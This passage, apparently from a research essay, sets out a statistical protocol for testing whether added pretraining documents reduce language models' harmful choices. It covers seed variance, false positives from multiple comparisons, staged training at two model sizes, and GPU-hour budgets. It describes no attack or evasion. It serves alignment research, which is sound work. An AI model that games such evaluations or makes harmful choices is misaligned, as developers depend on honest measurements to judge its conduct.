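With a 2-point deviation and one seed per model, chance would often produce a fall this large, and adding questions would not change that. The figures slightly overstate the error, because both models answer the same questions and comparing them question by question usually reduces it. The deviation for harmful choices may also differ from that for benchmark scores, but a developer can measure it by training the ordinary model several times.

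Comparing many options makes false successes more likely. If a developer tests ten sets of documents that have no effect, the chance that at least one will beat the control by two standard errors is up to about one in five. The winner of a large comparison therefore needs another run with new seeds before anyone relies on it.

### A protocol for behavioural changes

A developer can combine these precautions as follows.

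1. Write down the test, the smallest improvement worth paying for, the number of seeds and the rule for stopping, before training anything.
2. Check that the smallest model can do the test. The ordinary version should misbehave often enough for a fall to be visible, and fine-tuning it directly on good conduct should produce one.
3. Train the ordinary version with several seeds, and use the variation between them to confirm that the planned numbers of seeds and questions are sufficient.
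4. Train each option at the small size, with at least two learning rates.
5. Train the best option and the control at a second size, with new seeds. Vary the number and share of documents if the budget allows.
6. Put these models through the post-training planned for the release, including reinforcement learning, and take the deciding measurement afterwards.

Suppose a developer tests three options and a control at 1 billion parameters, with four seeds and two learning rates. The developer then runs the best option and the control four times each at 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens. This takes about 12,000 GPU-hours, including Tice and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning after every run.

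Reinforcement learning takes more compute, because a smaller model still needs the same number of tasks. If the compute falls only in proportion to the number of parameters, the ten-day stage described earlier would take about 3,300 GPU-hours for each 3-billion-parameter model, over three times as much as pretraining it. Applying the stage to the eight larger models would bring the protocol's total to about 38,000 GPU-hours. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the same stage would take only 27,700, so a developer at that scale would do better to train the full model twice. The whole protocol would add less than 0.05 per cent to the hypothetical run of 88 million GPU-hours.

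As a stopping rule, a developer might test an option at the second size only if it reduces the small model's harmful choices by at least 3 points and at least two standard errors. The developer would adopt the option if the reduction were at least as large at the second size, after reinforcement learning, and otherwise drop it. If the small model can barely do the test, it is reasonable to allow one trial at the second size anyway, but the developer should name that exception in advance. Without a fixed limit, a developer can keep adding seeds or changing the test until chance produces a favourable result.
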